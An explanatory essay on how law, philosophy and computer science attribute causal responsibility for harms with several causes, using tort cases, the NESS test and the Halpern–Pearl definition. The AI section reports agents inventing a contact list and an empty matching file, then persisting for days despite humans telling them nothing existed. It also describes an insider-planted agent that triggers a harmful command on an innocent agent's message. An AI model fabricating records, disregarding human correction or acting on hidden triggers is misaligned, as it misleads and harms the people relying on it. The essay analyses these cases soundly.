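# Attributing responsibility for harm when many actors change the world at once

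## Harm with several causes: the basic notions

Most harms have more than one cause. For example, someone may be injured in a crash because one driver was speeding, another failed to look, and the road was wet. A joint harm is a harm that several agents produce together, or that one agent's act produces along with natural events. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions, whether a person, a company, a robot or a piece of software. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have tried to work out how to trace such a harm to the agents involved, and what consequences those agents should face.

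An example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of US law on civil wrongs, illustrates most of the difficulty. Paul has parked his car at a viewpoint on the edge of a mountain. Able, Baker and Charlie, acting independently, carelessly lean on it at the same moment, and it rolls over a low kerb and down the mountain. None of them could have moved it alone, but any two could have. The Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, quoted the example in *June v. Union Carbide* (2009), a suit by residents of a Colorado uranium town who attributed their cancers and thyroid disease to the mill.

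Able can truthfully say that the car would have gone over without him, since Baker and Charlie were enough. Baker and Charlie can each say the same of themselves. Together, the three statements seem to imply that nobody wrecked the car, even though it would not have gone over without the three of them. The problem is the step from "it would have happened anyway" to "I didn't cause it", which relies on the but-for test. Under that test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails in cases of overdetermination, where the contributing acts were more than enough to cause the harm. The Restatement's drafters count all three men as causes, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, English and American courts impose liability in cases like this.

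Engineers have run into the same puzzle. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) scores a moving agent by how much its motion reduces the moves available to another agent, compared with a standard reference move. If two agents accelerate towards a third that stands between them, the third has no feasible move left. Yet each of the two scores zero, because if either one made its reference move instead, the other would still be on course to hit. A follow-up, *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026), detects the pair's influence by replacing the moves of the whole group at once. How much responsibility each member of the pair bears remains an open question.

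### Four questions about one push

The question "Is Able responsible?" combines four questions that are better kept separate: whether his push caused the fall, how much responsibility for the fall to assign to the push, whether he is to blame, and whether he must pay.

Causation is a yes-or-no matter of fact, and it doesn't depend on Able's state of mind. Any harm also has many causes. As the Tenth Circuit explained, many conditions, often innocent ones, have to coexist before careless conduct injures anyone. Paul's decision to park at the viewpoint is among the causes of his loss, but nobody would hold him responsible for the loss for that reason.

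Some causes seem to matter more than others, so it helps to measure responsibility in degrees. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) compares an election won 6–5 with one won 11–0. In both, every vote for the winner is a cause of the win. In the close election, any one of the six voters could have reversed the result, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the landslide, five others would have had to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. By the same method, each of the three pushers gets 1/2, since one of the others would have had to stay back before his push became decisive. Their degrees can add up to 1.5 because each measures how close a push came to being decisive, rather than a share of a fixed total.

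Blame depends partly on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The doctor's degree of responsibility may well be 1, but perhaps he is not to blame if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A court might instead ask what he ought to have known. The philosopher Sartorio points out more generally that people cause many things they could not have foreseen and cannot be morally assessed for. Suppose a guide had told Able that the car was a film prop bolted to the rock. His push would have the same effect on the car, but how much blame remains would depend on whether he should have checked.

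Able's degree of responsibility of one half does not mean that Able owes half the value of the car, because legal liability follows separate rules. A person can carelessly cause an injury and not be liable for it. In another of the Restatement's illustrations, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old, who drops it and breaks her toe. His carelessness caused the injury, but he is not liable for it, because what made his conduct careless was the danger that she might shoot someone. Liability can also exceed the degree of responsibility. Courts commonly hold each of several joint wrongdoers liable for the whole loss, and Chockler and Halpern note in the closing discussion of *Responsibility and Blame* that American tort practice sometimes does not use degrees below one.

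The questions do constrain one another, and this decided the Colorado case. The residents' experts called the mill's radiation a "substantial factor" in each illness, and one of them applied that label to any source that made up 5% of a person's total exposure. No expert testified that an illness would not have occurred without the mill, or that the mill's radiation was a necessary part of some set of conditions that would have produced it. The judges dismissed the injury claims for lack of proof of causation, so it no longer mattered how carelessly the company had behaved.

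### The car as an equation

Each of the four answers relies at some point on a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A structural causal model makes such claims explicit. It consists of a set of variables and an equation for each variable the model explains, which determines its value from the values of other variables. Factors outside the model, such as the three men's reasons for leaning on a stranger's car, are taken as given.

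Let A, B and C equal 1 if Able, Baker and Charlie push, and 0 if they don't. Let F equal 1 if the car falls. Then:

F = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2, and F = 0 otherwise.

All three pushed, so the sum was 3 and F was 1. To find out what Able's push changed, we perform an intervention. We replace whatever determined A with A = 0, leave every other equation alone, and compute again. The sum is now 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and F is still 1, which supports Able's excuse that the car would have moved without him. If we set both A and B to 0, the sum is 1 and the car stays put.

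In Chockler and Halpern's definition, an intervention sets only the chosen variable, and does so from outside the model. This is different from learning the variable's value. Someone who learned that Able had stayed back might guess that he had seen a warning sign, and that Baker and Charlie had probably seen it too, but the calculation excludes that guess.

They also warn that the choice of variables may not be obvious, even though the equations typically are. The equation above records who pushed but not when. Charlie might have put his weight on the car just as the other two were already tipping it over the edge, too late to make a difference. F would still have the same value, and only a model with extra variables for timing could exclude him as a cause.

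Holding the other agents' acts fixed while A changes means keeping Baker's and Charlie's values as they actually were. This modelling choice can reverse the answer. Suppose Baker leans on the car only because he sees Able do it, so that B = A. If A is set to 0 and the equations run, B also drops to 0, the sum falls to 1, and the car is safe. If B is held at 1, the car is still lost. Whether Able is a but-for cause therefore depends on whether we hold fixed Baker's act or his way of responding to Able. The Restatement avoids the issue by stipulating that the three act independently and at once, which is seldom true in real cases.

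One philosophical argument supports holding the other actors' acts fixed when assessing each actor's responsibility. *Who Is Responsible*, an essay in an Indiana University philosophy newsletter (2023), considers two people who kill someone together, each relying on the other's contribution. If the partner's contribution counts as part of the background, like gravity when someone pushes a victim off a cliff, each killer is as fully responsible as if he had acted alone. The argument is persuasive for two killers, but it fails in the car example. With Baker's and Charlie's pushes in the background, Able's push adds nothing, and the same reasoning excuses Baker and Charlie. The principle therefore cannot be a complete account of shared responsibility.

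### Before the push and after it

The discussion so far has assumed that the car has already fallen. Judging Able at that point is backward-looking, since we know what everyone did and can compare it with what might have happened instead. Able's own problem before he acts is forward-looking, because he doesn't know what B and C will be.

Able's push will decide the outcome only if exactly one of the other two pushes. If each of them pushes independently with probability p, the chance of that is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.18 at p = 0.9, and 0 at p = 1. The surer Able is that the others will push, the less his own restraint seems to matter. But the excuse that one's push made no difference, which clears no one afterwards, is just as bad as advice beforehand. If all three are sure that the others will push, and each holds back only from acts that would make a difference, none of them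 has a reason to hold back and the car goes over.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, assign numbers to forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. Three people lie injured after a car accident, four bystanders can help, and it takes three helpers to save everyone. Before anyone acts, the four have equal power to prevent a death, and each has a forward-looking responsibility of 1/4. Now suppose that bystander 1 helps, that 2 and 3 do not, and that 4 does not but would have if 3 had. Someone dies. Backward-looking responsibility is then 0 for bystander 1, 1/6 each for 2 and 4, and 2/3 for 3. Bystander 3 could have prevented the death by deciding to help, because 1 was already helping and 4 would have followed, whereas 2 or 4 would have needed someone else to change course too. This result depends on holding fixed 4's readiness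 to follow. If the calculation had held 4's inaction fixed instead, 3 would also have needed someone else to change course.

### Why wind is different

If a gust of wind as strong as one man took Charlie's place, the equation and any answer computed from it would stay the same, so nature can be a cause on exactly the same terms as a person.

Unlike a person, a gust of wind can't be blamed or made to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two broad views of what liability is for. Legal economists see it as a way to influence future behaviour, and liability can't influence the wind. On the rival view, tort law exists so that those who culpably cause harm put it right, and the wind isn't culpable. On both views, then, the loss has to fall on Able, Baker or Paul. The Restatement's drafters accordingly give the two situations separate rules. As Anthony Sebok reports in *Damages*,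 when two wrongful acts simultaneously cause a harm, both wrongdoers are liable for all or part of it, while a different provision covers a wrongful act that coincides with an innocent cause.

The contrast is clearest when the other cause comes later. Suppose Able leaves the car teetering on the kerb. He is still liable if an ordinary breeze tips it over, since only an extraordinarily large natural event would end his liability. He is probably not liable if a sane adult deliberately pushes it over, but he would be if that person were merely careless. Courts in effect let a free and deliberate choice displace an earlier cause, and they look for such a choice only in people.

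### Agents that act for someone else

AI agents fit neither category well. Unlike wind, they select actions and adjust them to what others do. But Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the agents' identities are transient, so deterrents such as dismissal or liability don't work on them. They argue that someone identifiable should be answerable for each agent. What caused the harm is then a separate question from who pays for it, since the cause is software and the person or company that pays may have been nowhere near the event.

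Their framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may run all the agents, several organisations may agree on a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. Attribution, meaning the assignment of causal responsibility to agents and to those they act for, can fail in three ways. The record may have gaps. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may still be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm resulted from many individually reasonable actions, in which case responsibility can be assigned only to the whole set of agents. Better logging helps with the first problem and may help with the second, but it does not help with the third, which closely resembles Able's problem.

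In an episode they recount from mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people during a public experiment called the AI Village. Another model, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. A good log would show which model invented the list and which created the file, but not how to divide responsibility for the wasted days between them.

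When the agents belong to different organisations, even the log is in doubt, because each organisation keeps its own records and nobody can follow the chain from one organisation to another. Reid and colleagues recommend verifiable identities for agents, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each participant on its own part of the record. They note that a signature commits the participant to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true.

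These questions are more pressing when money is at stake. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, consider fleets of robots commanded by language models, where a machine vendor, a software provider, a factory operator and an insurer each have reason to blame someone else after an accident. They object to tools that name a single culprit even when a harm had more than enough causes. Their system reports separately on whether an agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what the harm cost.

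One attack they analyse shows why the separation is needed. A malicious insider sets up an agent to issue a harmful command whenever a certain innocent agent's message is present, and to behave well otherwise. Without that message the harm would not occur, so the innocent agent is a but-for cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1. This is B = A again, except that Able has done nothing wrong. Du and Chen clear such an agent by requiring a breach of duty as well as causation. An AI agent whose only instruction was to avoid being a but-for cause of harm would have no such defence, and among enough malicious agents it could comply only by sending no messages.

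## When an act counts as a cause although others acted too

In a structural causal model, an act C = c is a but-for cause of an outcome E = e if both actually occurred and setting C to some other value, then recomputing the model's equations, changes E. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence, and lawyers in English-speaking countries use it as their main test of factual causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the test's appeal to the fact that, when we hold people responsible, we care whether the defendant made a difference to how things turned out.

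The but-for test can include too many causes or too few. In the main judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a dispute about pandemic insurance, Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt thought the more conspicuous fault was that it includes too many. If a ship sinks in a storm with its cargo, the test counts both the storm and the building of the ship as causes, because the cargo would also have been safe if nobody had built the ship. Courts exclude the extra causes with other rules, mainly by asking whose conduct was wrongful and whether the harm was too remote from it. Those rules can't restore a real cause that the but-for test leaves out, so if the court has no other test for causation, the claim fails at that stage.

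### Two fires, three pushers and a fire that comes too late

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, a railway's fire merged with another fire and the two burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire would have burned the property without the other, so under the but-for test neither was a cause. Wright (2001) calls this conclusion absurd in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*.

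Able, Baker and Charlie present a slightly harder case of overdetermination than the railway does, because none of their pushes was necessary for the damage or sufficient to cause it. The railway would at least have done the damage by itself.

Now suppose the fires never merge. In this case, called preemption, one fire burns the house down at noon and another reaches the ashes an hour later. Only the noon fire destroyed the house, but it too fails the but-for test, because without it the house would still have burned down by evening.

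One way to save the test is to describe the harm more exactly. Without the noon fire, the house would not have burned down *at noon*. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, consider this approach in the case of a man who is shot and poisoned, with both taking effect at the same moment. Without the bullet he would not have bled, so he would not have died in quite that way. They object that an exact enough description turns almost everything into a cause. A nearby pedestrian exerts a slight gravitational pull on the bullet, so without the pedestrian the man would not have died in precisely that way either.

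The American Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) kept the but-for test but added an exception in section 432, which allowed a negligent force to count as a cause when two forces were "actively operating" and each was sufficient of itself. Wright shows that this wording fails for the late fire on either reading of "sufficient". If it means that a fire would have been enough, the late fire wrongly qualifies. If it means that a fire was actually enough, the late fire doesn't qualify, but neither does the noon fire, because the exception requires *each* force to have been sufficient.

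The exception also leaves out people whose contributions were too small to cause the harm alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, 26 mill owners each discharged a little sewage into a creek. No single discharge would have done any harm by itself, and it seems clear that none was necessary for the harm that occurred. Together the discharges produced a stench that made the plaintiff's land downstream useless, and the court held that all of the owners had caused it. The ruling seems right, but neither the but-for test nor the exception explains why.

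### The NESS test

Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", develops an idea that the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré published in 1959. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and the other conditions in the set would not have been enough without it.

The word "necessary" is weaker here than in the but-for test. Wright, G'sell and Ferey (2016), in *Introduction*, distinguish three strengths of necessity. A condition can be necessary for every harm of that kind, as oxygen is for an ordinary house fire. It can be necessary given everything else that was happening, which is what the but-for test requires. Or it can be necessary only to complete one set of conditions sufficient for the harm, even if other sufficient sets were also present.

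For the merged fires, one such set contains the railway's fire but not the other fire, along with oxygen, fuel along the route, the absence of a downpour, and a house still standing when the fire arrived. These conditions were enough to burn the house, and without the railway's fire they would not have been, so the railway's fire was a cause. The other fire was also a cause, because it plays the same role in a matching set. Requiring each element to be necessary to the set's sufficiency excludes irrelevant facts. If the person who lit the fire had a pink ribbon in her hair, the ribbon would not count as a cause, because the set would be sufficient without it.

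Similarly, with the car where it stood, Able's and Baker's pushes were enough to send it over whatever Charlie did, but Baker's push alone was not. Able's push therefore completes a sufficient set, and so does each of the others. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) formalizes this step. The values of some variables are sufficient for an outcome if the equation for that outcome gives the same result for every possible value of the remaining variables. With A = 1 and B = 1, the equation gives F = 1 whether C is 0 or 1, but with B = 1 alone, F could still be 0.

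Suppose it took N of the mill owners' discharges to ruin the land. Then any one owner's discharge, together with N − 1 of the others, forms a set that is sufficient to ruin the land but would not be if any discharge were removed.

The late fire fails the test because its set of conditions includes a house to burn, and by one o'clock the house was gone. Wright requires every condition in the set to have actually been present, so a fire that would have been sufficient if it had arrived earlier doesn't count.

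Causes are harder to identify when contributions are unequal. Suppose one factory releases 15 units of waste and another releases 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. The larger release is a but-for cause, since 13 units are too few. The smaller release was neither necessary nor sufficient. Wright still counts it as a cause, because 13 units and *at least one* unit of the other factory's waste make a sufficient set. He denies that this is a verbal trick, since the extra unit was really there. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) thinks the answer should depend on what the larger polluter could have done. If its only control was a switch that released all 15 units or none, a release of one unit wasn't a possible event and can't be put in the set.

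Wright's answer is convincing for liquids that mix in a river, where part of the larger release can be considered separately, but less convincing for a shareholder who can only cast 15 votes as a block. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts always impose liability for the contribution that was sufficient, but are inconsistent about smaller contributions that were neither sufficient nor necessary.

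### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl approached the problem from the other side. They kept the but-for question but asked it with some facts held in place. Their definition has gone through several versions since 2001. The version in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, is the simplest, and has three clauses. An act, or a group of acts, is a cause of an outcome if:

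- AC1: the acts and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: there is some other way of setting the acts, and some collection of other variables that we may freeze at the values they actually had, such that the outcome no longer happens.
- AC3: no smaller part of the group satisfies the first two clauses.

If nothing needs freezing and the group has one member, the definition is the same as the but-for test, so every but-for cause also counts as a cause under the definition.

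Able's push by itself is not a cause, because it fails AC2. With A set to 0 the car still falls, and freezing B or C doesn't change that, because both equal 1 anyway. Able's and Baker's pushes together are a cause. With A and B both set to 0 the car stays where it is, so the pair satisfies AC2. Neither push satisfies AC2 on its own, so the pair also satisfies AC3. The same calculation works for Able and Charlie and for Baker and Charlie. The three pushes together are not a cause, because two are enough to satisfy AC2.

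Each man is thus *part* of two causes. Halpern comments that what we call causes in everyday speech often correspond to such parts. His example is a forest fire with two sources, a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Under the newer definition, the pair is the cause if either source alone would have been enough, but each is a cause in its own right if the wood was so wet that it took both. NESS does not preserve this difference, because it classifies both sources as causes in either situation.

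Preemption requires a more detailed model. If we include only the two fires and the burned house, nothing distinguishes the noon fire from the late one. Let N and L equal 1 if someone lights the noon fire and the late fire. Let H equal 1 if the noon fire burns the house, and K equal 1 if the late fire does. D equals 1 if the house is destroyed. Then:

H = N

K = 1 if L = 1 and H = 0, and K = 0 otherwise

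D = 1 if H = 1 or K = 1, and D = 0 otherwise

N, L and H were actually 1, and K was 0. To test the noon fire, we set N to 0 and freeze K at its actual value of 0. Nothing then burns the house, so the noon fire is a cause. To test the late fire, we set L to 0. The house is still lost, whichever variables we freeze at their actual values, so the late fire is neither a cause nor part of one.

Freezing K looks a little like cheating, since without the noon fire the late fire would have burned the house. Halpern defends it by saying that we already argue about such cases this way. If someone says that the late fire would have burned the house, we reply that it didn't.

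The earlier versions let the analyst set other variables to values they never had, so each pusher is a cause outright. We may imagine that Charlie stayed back, which makes Able's push decisive. But this freedom also produces strange causes. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood pointed out that when 17 people vote for one candidate and two for another, the two losing voters are not causes of the result, yet they become causes if we add a third candidate who gets no votes. The 2015 version avoids this. It also no longer counts the smaller polluter as a cause, even as part of one. With the other factory's release frozen at 15 units, removing the smaller factory's 13 units does not change the outcome, and the two releases together fail AC3 because the larger one passes alone.

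Whether an act counts as a cause depends on the model, and small changes to the model can change the answer. Suppose we add variables for the ways the car could go over: Able and Baker alone, Able and Charlie alone, Baker and Charlie alone, or all three. If we hold "Baker and Charlie alone" at its actual value of 0 and set Able's variable, A, to 0, the car stays put, so Able is now a cause rather than only part of one. Halpern accepts the same result for the forest fire, reasoning that anyone who includes such variables must care how the fire came about.

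He also accepts a model in which the only extra variable is "match without lightning", which makes the lightning a cause but not the match. That may be reasonable for a scientist who is interested only in lightning, but in a lawsuit the arsonist's lawyer could use the model to argue that the match did not cause the fire. Enno Fischer's *Broken brakes and dreaming drivers* (2024, PhilArchive) argues that definitions of this kind can help lawyers only if someone can supply suitable models of legal cases. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found that the 2015 definition can also pick out the wrong acts when agents act in sequence and respond to one another.

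### What courts do

The but-for test is the general rule in Section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Under Section 27, if each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time had the others not occurred, each counts as a factual cause. Both fires in *Kingston* meet this condition, but the late fire does not, because on its own it would have burned the house an hour later.

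Able's push doesn't fit the wording of section 27 because, on its own, it would have achieved nothing. The drafters cover his push in a comment, which treats any two of the three pushes as a sufficient set and each push in that set as necessary to it. This is in substance the NESS test.

In the older cases, liability could depend on whether anyone was to blame for the other fire. Wisconsin's Supreme Court refused compensation in *Cook v. Minneapolis* (1898), where a railway's fire had merged with one for which nobody was responsible. Minnesota's Supreme Court declined to follow that rule in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), holding it sufficient that the railway's fire was a material or substantial factor in the loss. Seven years later, in *Kingston*, the Wisconsin court held the railway liable on the basis that the other fire also had a human origin,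 and said the railway would not have been liable if that fire had been natural.

The Wisconsin rule is hard to defend as a view about causation, because a fire's origin has no effect on how it burns. The argument for it concerns compensation. If the railway had been careful, lightning would still have burned the house and the owner would have had nobody to sue, so damages would leave the owner better off than if the railway had done no wrong. This argument is much weaker when the other fire is also wrongful, because the owner would then have had a claim against whoever set it.

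The Third Restatement treats causation and damages separately. On causation it follows *Anderson*, so the railway has committed a complete legal wrong even if the other fire was natural. The draft section on remedies takes no position on what, if anything, the railway must pay. Anthony Sebok explains in *Damages* that the drafters were drawn both to the principle that a wrongdoer must repair everything that naturally follows from the wrong and to the principle that nobody need repair a loss that nature had made inevitable, and could not choose between them.

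The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts today almost always impose liability when the alternative cause was natural. They treat failures to act differently. Fumerton and Kress mention a mechanic who fails to repair a car's brakes and a driver who then never presses the pedal. Either failure was enough for the crash. In such cases most courts hold neither person liable, and no court imposes liability if one of the two sufficient absences is natural.

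### Twenty people and a bus

*FCA v Arch* raised the problem of the three pushers on a national scale. Thousands of British businesses had claimed for income they lost when the government restricted trade in March 2020. Many of their policies covered losses from a notifiable disease that occurred within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers replied that the government had acted because of cases in the whole country, and would have imposed the same restrictions even if there had been no cases within 25 miles of a given shop.

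The judges agreed that this was probably true. But the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator that brought the case for the policyholders, had produced a map showing that just 20 circles of that radius would cover almost all of England. If the insurers' argument were applied to each circle in turn, none of the circles' cases would count as a cause of the restrictions.

Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt adapted an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. Twenty people together push a bus over a cliff, when 13 or 14 would have been enough. Nobody's participation was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's actions destroyed the bus. The judges also gave other examples, such as a company's directors voting unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. The court held that each case of Covid-19 up to the date of a government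 measure was an equal cause of that measure. A policyholder therefore needed to show only one such case within the radius set by the policy.

The UK Supreme Court also overruled a decision that two of its judges had helped to make. A hurricane had damaged a hotel in New Orleans and devastated the city around it, and the insurer argued that even an undamaged hotel would have had no guests. George Leggatt, as one of three arbitrators, and then Hamblen, as the judge on appeal, had accepted that argument, which the Supreme Court now rejected.

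It is less clear how far the reasoning extends beyond insurance. Wright had argued that whether a tiny contribution is a cause is purely a question of fact, and that reluctance to call it one reflects a judgment about responsibility. The judges disagreed, because they thought that whether one of very many events counts as a cause must depend on the context, which here meant the risks the insurers had agreed to cover. *FCA v Arch* removes an obstacle to liability by holding that an event can be a cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient, but it doesn't follow that a careless person who made a comparable contribution would have to pay.

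### What "sufficient" means

Most objections to NESS concern what counts as a sufficient set. Halpern's 2014 paper discusses one of Wright's own examples. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. We want to say that David killed her. But the poisoning and the drinking seem to form a sufficient set, and the drinking would not be sufficient without the poisoning, so Claire seems to pass the test. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison would have taken effect, and she was already dead by then.

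Halpern doesn't see why the set needs that condition, because once Pamela drank the poisoned tea, she was going to die. If she was alive when the poison took effect, it killed her, and if she wasn't, she was already dead. He also asks where the additions stop. If some people are immune to the poison, we must add that Pamela wasn't, and if there is an antidote, we must add that nobody gave it to her.

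Fumerton and Kress make the same point with a boat that arrives late because a collapsed bridge blocks the river. Another bridge has collapsed further along and would have stopped the boat anyway. Wright says the further bridge wasn't a cause of the delay, because the boat never reached it. But the river was in fact blocked there, the boat was on the near side, and there was no other route. Those facts and the laws of nature entail that the boat couldn't arrive on time.

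In reply, Wright clarified that he means *causal* sufficiency. The harm must follow from the conditions by a causal law, which runs from conditions to result, and every condition the law requires must have held on the occasion. A rapidly falling barometer may guarantee a storm, but it doesn't produce one. A blocked river delays a boat by stopping it when it gets there, so the boat must have reached the blockage.

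This deals with the examples, but Fumerton and Kress think it makes the test circular, because the test now defines a cause by means of causal laws. The objection seems fair if NESS is meant to explain what causation *is*, but it is much weaker against NESS as a way of deciding cases. We know that fires need fuel and that poison kills only the living without having decided who burned this house or killed Pamela. The Halpern–Pearl definition also relies on general causal knowledge, since somebody has to write the equations. Beckers, who reads the equations as causal laws, concludes that Wright's test and structural models are compatible, although Wright distrusts the models.

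Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already built a version of NESS inside causal models and identified conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition as it then stood. Beckers combines the approaches by requiring both that an act pass the NESS test and that some alternative to the act would not have passed it in the same way. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens imposed the second condition too strictly and got ordinary preemption wrong, so the newer definition relaxes that condition.

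Chance is a separate difficulty. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb whose trigger is a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years. The element happens to decay after five minutes, and the bomb destroys a house. Nothing beforehand guaranteed the explosion, so planting the bomb was apparently not part of any set of conditions sufficient for it. The but-for test correctly counts the planting as a cause, but it fails too if a neighbour has planted an ordinary bomb set to go off ten minutes later.

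NESS can handle this example, because the decay is one of the conditions that existed before the explosion. The bomb and the decay together were enough to cause the harm, and the decay alone would have harmed nobody. The objection is much stronger when the wrongful act works by chance. Suppose radiation from a uranium mill raises everyone's risk of cancer, and which of them fall ill is truly random. Then no set of conditions that includes the exposure guarantees anyone's illness. Structural models don't avoid this problem. Halpern keeps the equations deterministic and puts whatever they leave out into background variables, which assumes that there is a fact about what would have happened to a given patient without the mill.

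Wright and Ingeborg Puppe, as summarised by Wright and colleagues, advise admitting when nobody can establish the cause, and then asking separately whether justice calls for a second-best rule, such as making the defendant disprove causation. This is sensible advice for judges, but it does not answer the philosophical objection.

Stapleton avoids sufficiency altogether. Under the test she calls "extended but-for", an act is a cause if, without it, either the harm would not have happened or some actual contribution to what the harm required would have been missing. Able's act is a cause because it supplied some of the force needed to get the car over the kerb, although the total force was more than enough. The late fire is not a cause because it supplied no heat while the house was standing. The test also doesn't require listing every condition down to the missing antidote. But it depends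 on the phrase "actual contribution" as Wright's depends on "sufficient", and an opponent could ask for a definition of that too. The two scholars are closer than their exchanges suggest. Wright notes that Stapleton accepts NESS, in combination with the but-for test, for deciding factual contribution, and that her complaint was about his claim that it captures the essence of causation.

A last complaint is that NESS counts too many things as causes. If a railway switchman fails to pull a lever and two trains collide, the sufficient set has to include the fact that nobody was watching him, so the fact that Bill Gates wasn't watching him counts as a cause. Fumerton and Kress, who raise the example, don't think the problem is very serious. Courts look only at wrongful conduct, and Gates had no duty to watch the switchman. The but-for test also counts too many things as causes, as the sunken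 cargo example shows.

Wright (2021) reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics now generally accept NESS and that courts increasingly accept it once they hear of it. But he has conceded that jurors cannot be expected to work through its technical steps.

### The cases side by side

In the bus example, the table assumes that 14 of the 20 people were needed. At least seven would therefore have to stay back to save the bus, so every group of seven is a cause under the 2015 definition.

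| Case | But-for test | NESS, as Wright reads it | Halpern–Pearl definition (2015) | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrongful fires merge, either enough | Neither | Both | The pair; each fire is part of a cause | Liability for both |
| A wrongful and a natural fire merge, either enough | Neither | Both | The pair; each fire is part of a cause | Older US cases divided; now almost always liability; the Restatement (Third) leaves damages open |
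| Three push a car, any two enough | Nobody | All three | Each pair; each push is part of a cause | Liability for all three |
| Twenty push a bus, 14 enough | Nobody | All 20 | Each group of seven; each push is part of a cause | Each a cause, in the reasoning of *FCA v Arch* |
| Noon fire burns the house, late fire finds ashes | Neither | Noon fire only | Noon fire only, if the model shows which fire burned the house | Liability for the noon fire only |
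| Releases of 15 and 13 units, 14 enough | The 15 units only | Both | The 15 units only | Liability for the larger release; inconsistent for the smaller |

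## Harms that unfold step by step as agents respond to one another

In most of the cases so far, people acted independently. But one person's act often prompts the next person's, as when Baker leans on the car only because he sees Able do it. Whether Able is a but-for cause then depends on whether, when we imagine Able not pushing, we hold Baker's push fixed or let him respond.

When we ask what would have happened if one person had acted differently, it sometimes seems clearly right to let the later person's response change too. Suppose Ann brakes hard on a two-lane road for no reason, and Bill, driving behind her, swerves to avoid her and hits a cyclist. If Ann had not braked, Bill would not have swerved and the cyclist would be safe. Holding his swerve fixed would excuse Ann, and the same method would excuse anyone else who does harm through another person, such as a dispatcher who sends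 an ambulance to the wrong address.

In other cases, letting people respond gives the wrong answer. Suppose Ann pours weedkiller into a neighbour's pond, and Carl is waiting with a can of his own in case she doesn't. If we remove Ann's act and let Carl respond, the fish die anyway, so Ann is not a but-for cause of their deaths, even though she plainly caused them. If we instead hold fixed the fact that Carl did nothing, the fish live and Ann counts as a cause. This is a case of preemption like the late fire, except that the backup cause is a person.

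The Halpern–Pearl definition handles both cases because it lets the analyst hold other acts fixed but doesn't require it. That freedom can also yield causes that nobody would accept, as a later example will show.

### When a later choice releases the first actor

When courts decide what harm an act caused, they generally include harm that results from other people's responses to it. If someone strikes a carriage and the passenger leaps out to save herself, the person who struck it has caused her injuries, even if she would have been unhurt had she stayed in her seat. Abrams (2023) cites an 1816 English case to this effect in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*.

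Courts then ask, under the heading of proximate cause, whether someone's later act releases the first actor from responsibility. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions. The later act must contribute significantly to the harm. The later actor must be a responsible person, so not a small child or someone very drunk, and must act voluntarily, not forced by threats or a legal duty. The first actor must not have supplied the motive. The later actor must also be seriously at fault, usually because he intended the harm.

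A waiter who serves a cup without knowing that it contains poison therefore doesn't release the poisoner. He acts freely, but he is innocent.

*Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910) shows that responsibility for a harm can depend on a later actor's state of mind. The defendant had negligently spilled gasoline, and a man lit a cigar and threw the match on the ground. The court held that the spill and the match jointly caused the fire if he threw the match carelessly, but that his act superseded the spill if he meant to start a fire. Yet, as Abrams points out, the match and the gasoline both caused the fire whatever the man intended.

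The courts' rule on deliberate and careless acts must be at least partly about who should answer for a harm that two people both caused. Holding deliberate acts fixed and letting careless ones respond would explain why a deliberate swerve by Bill might release Ann, but it doesn't explain *Watson*. The spill in that case is a but-for cause whether or not we hold the throw fixed, because a match that lands on dry ground starts no fire.

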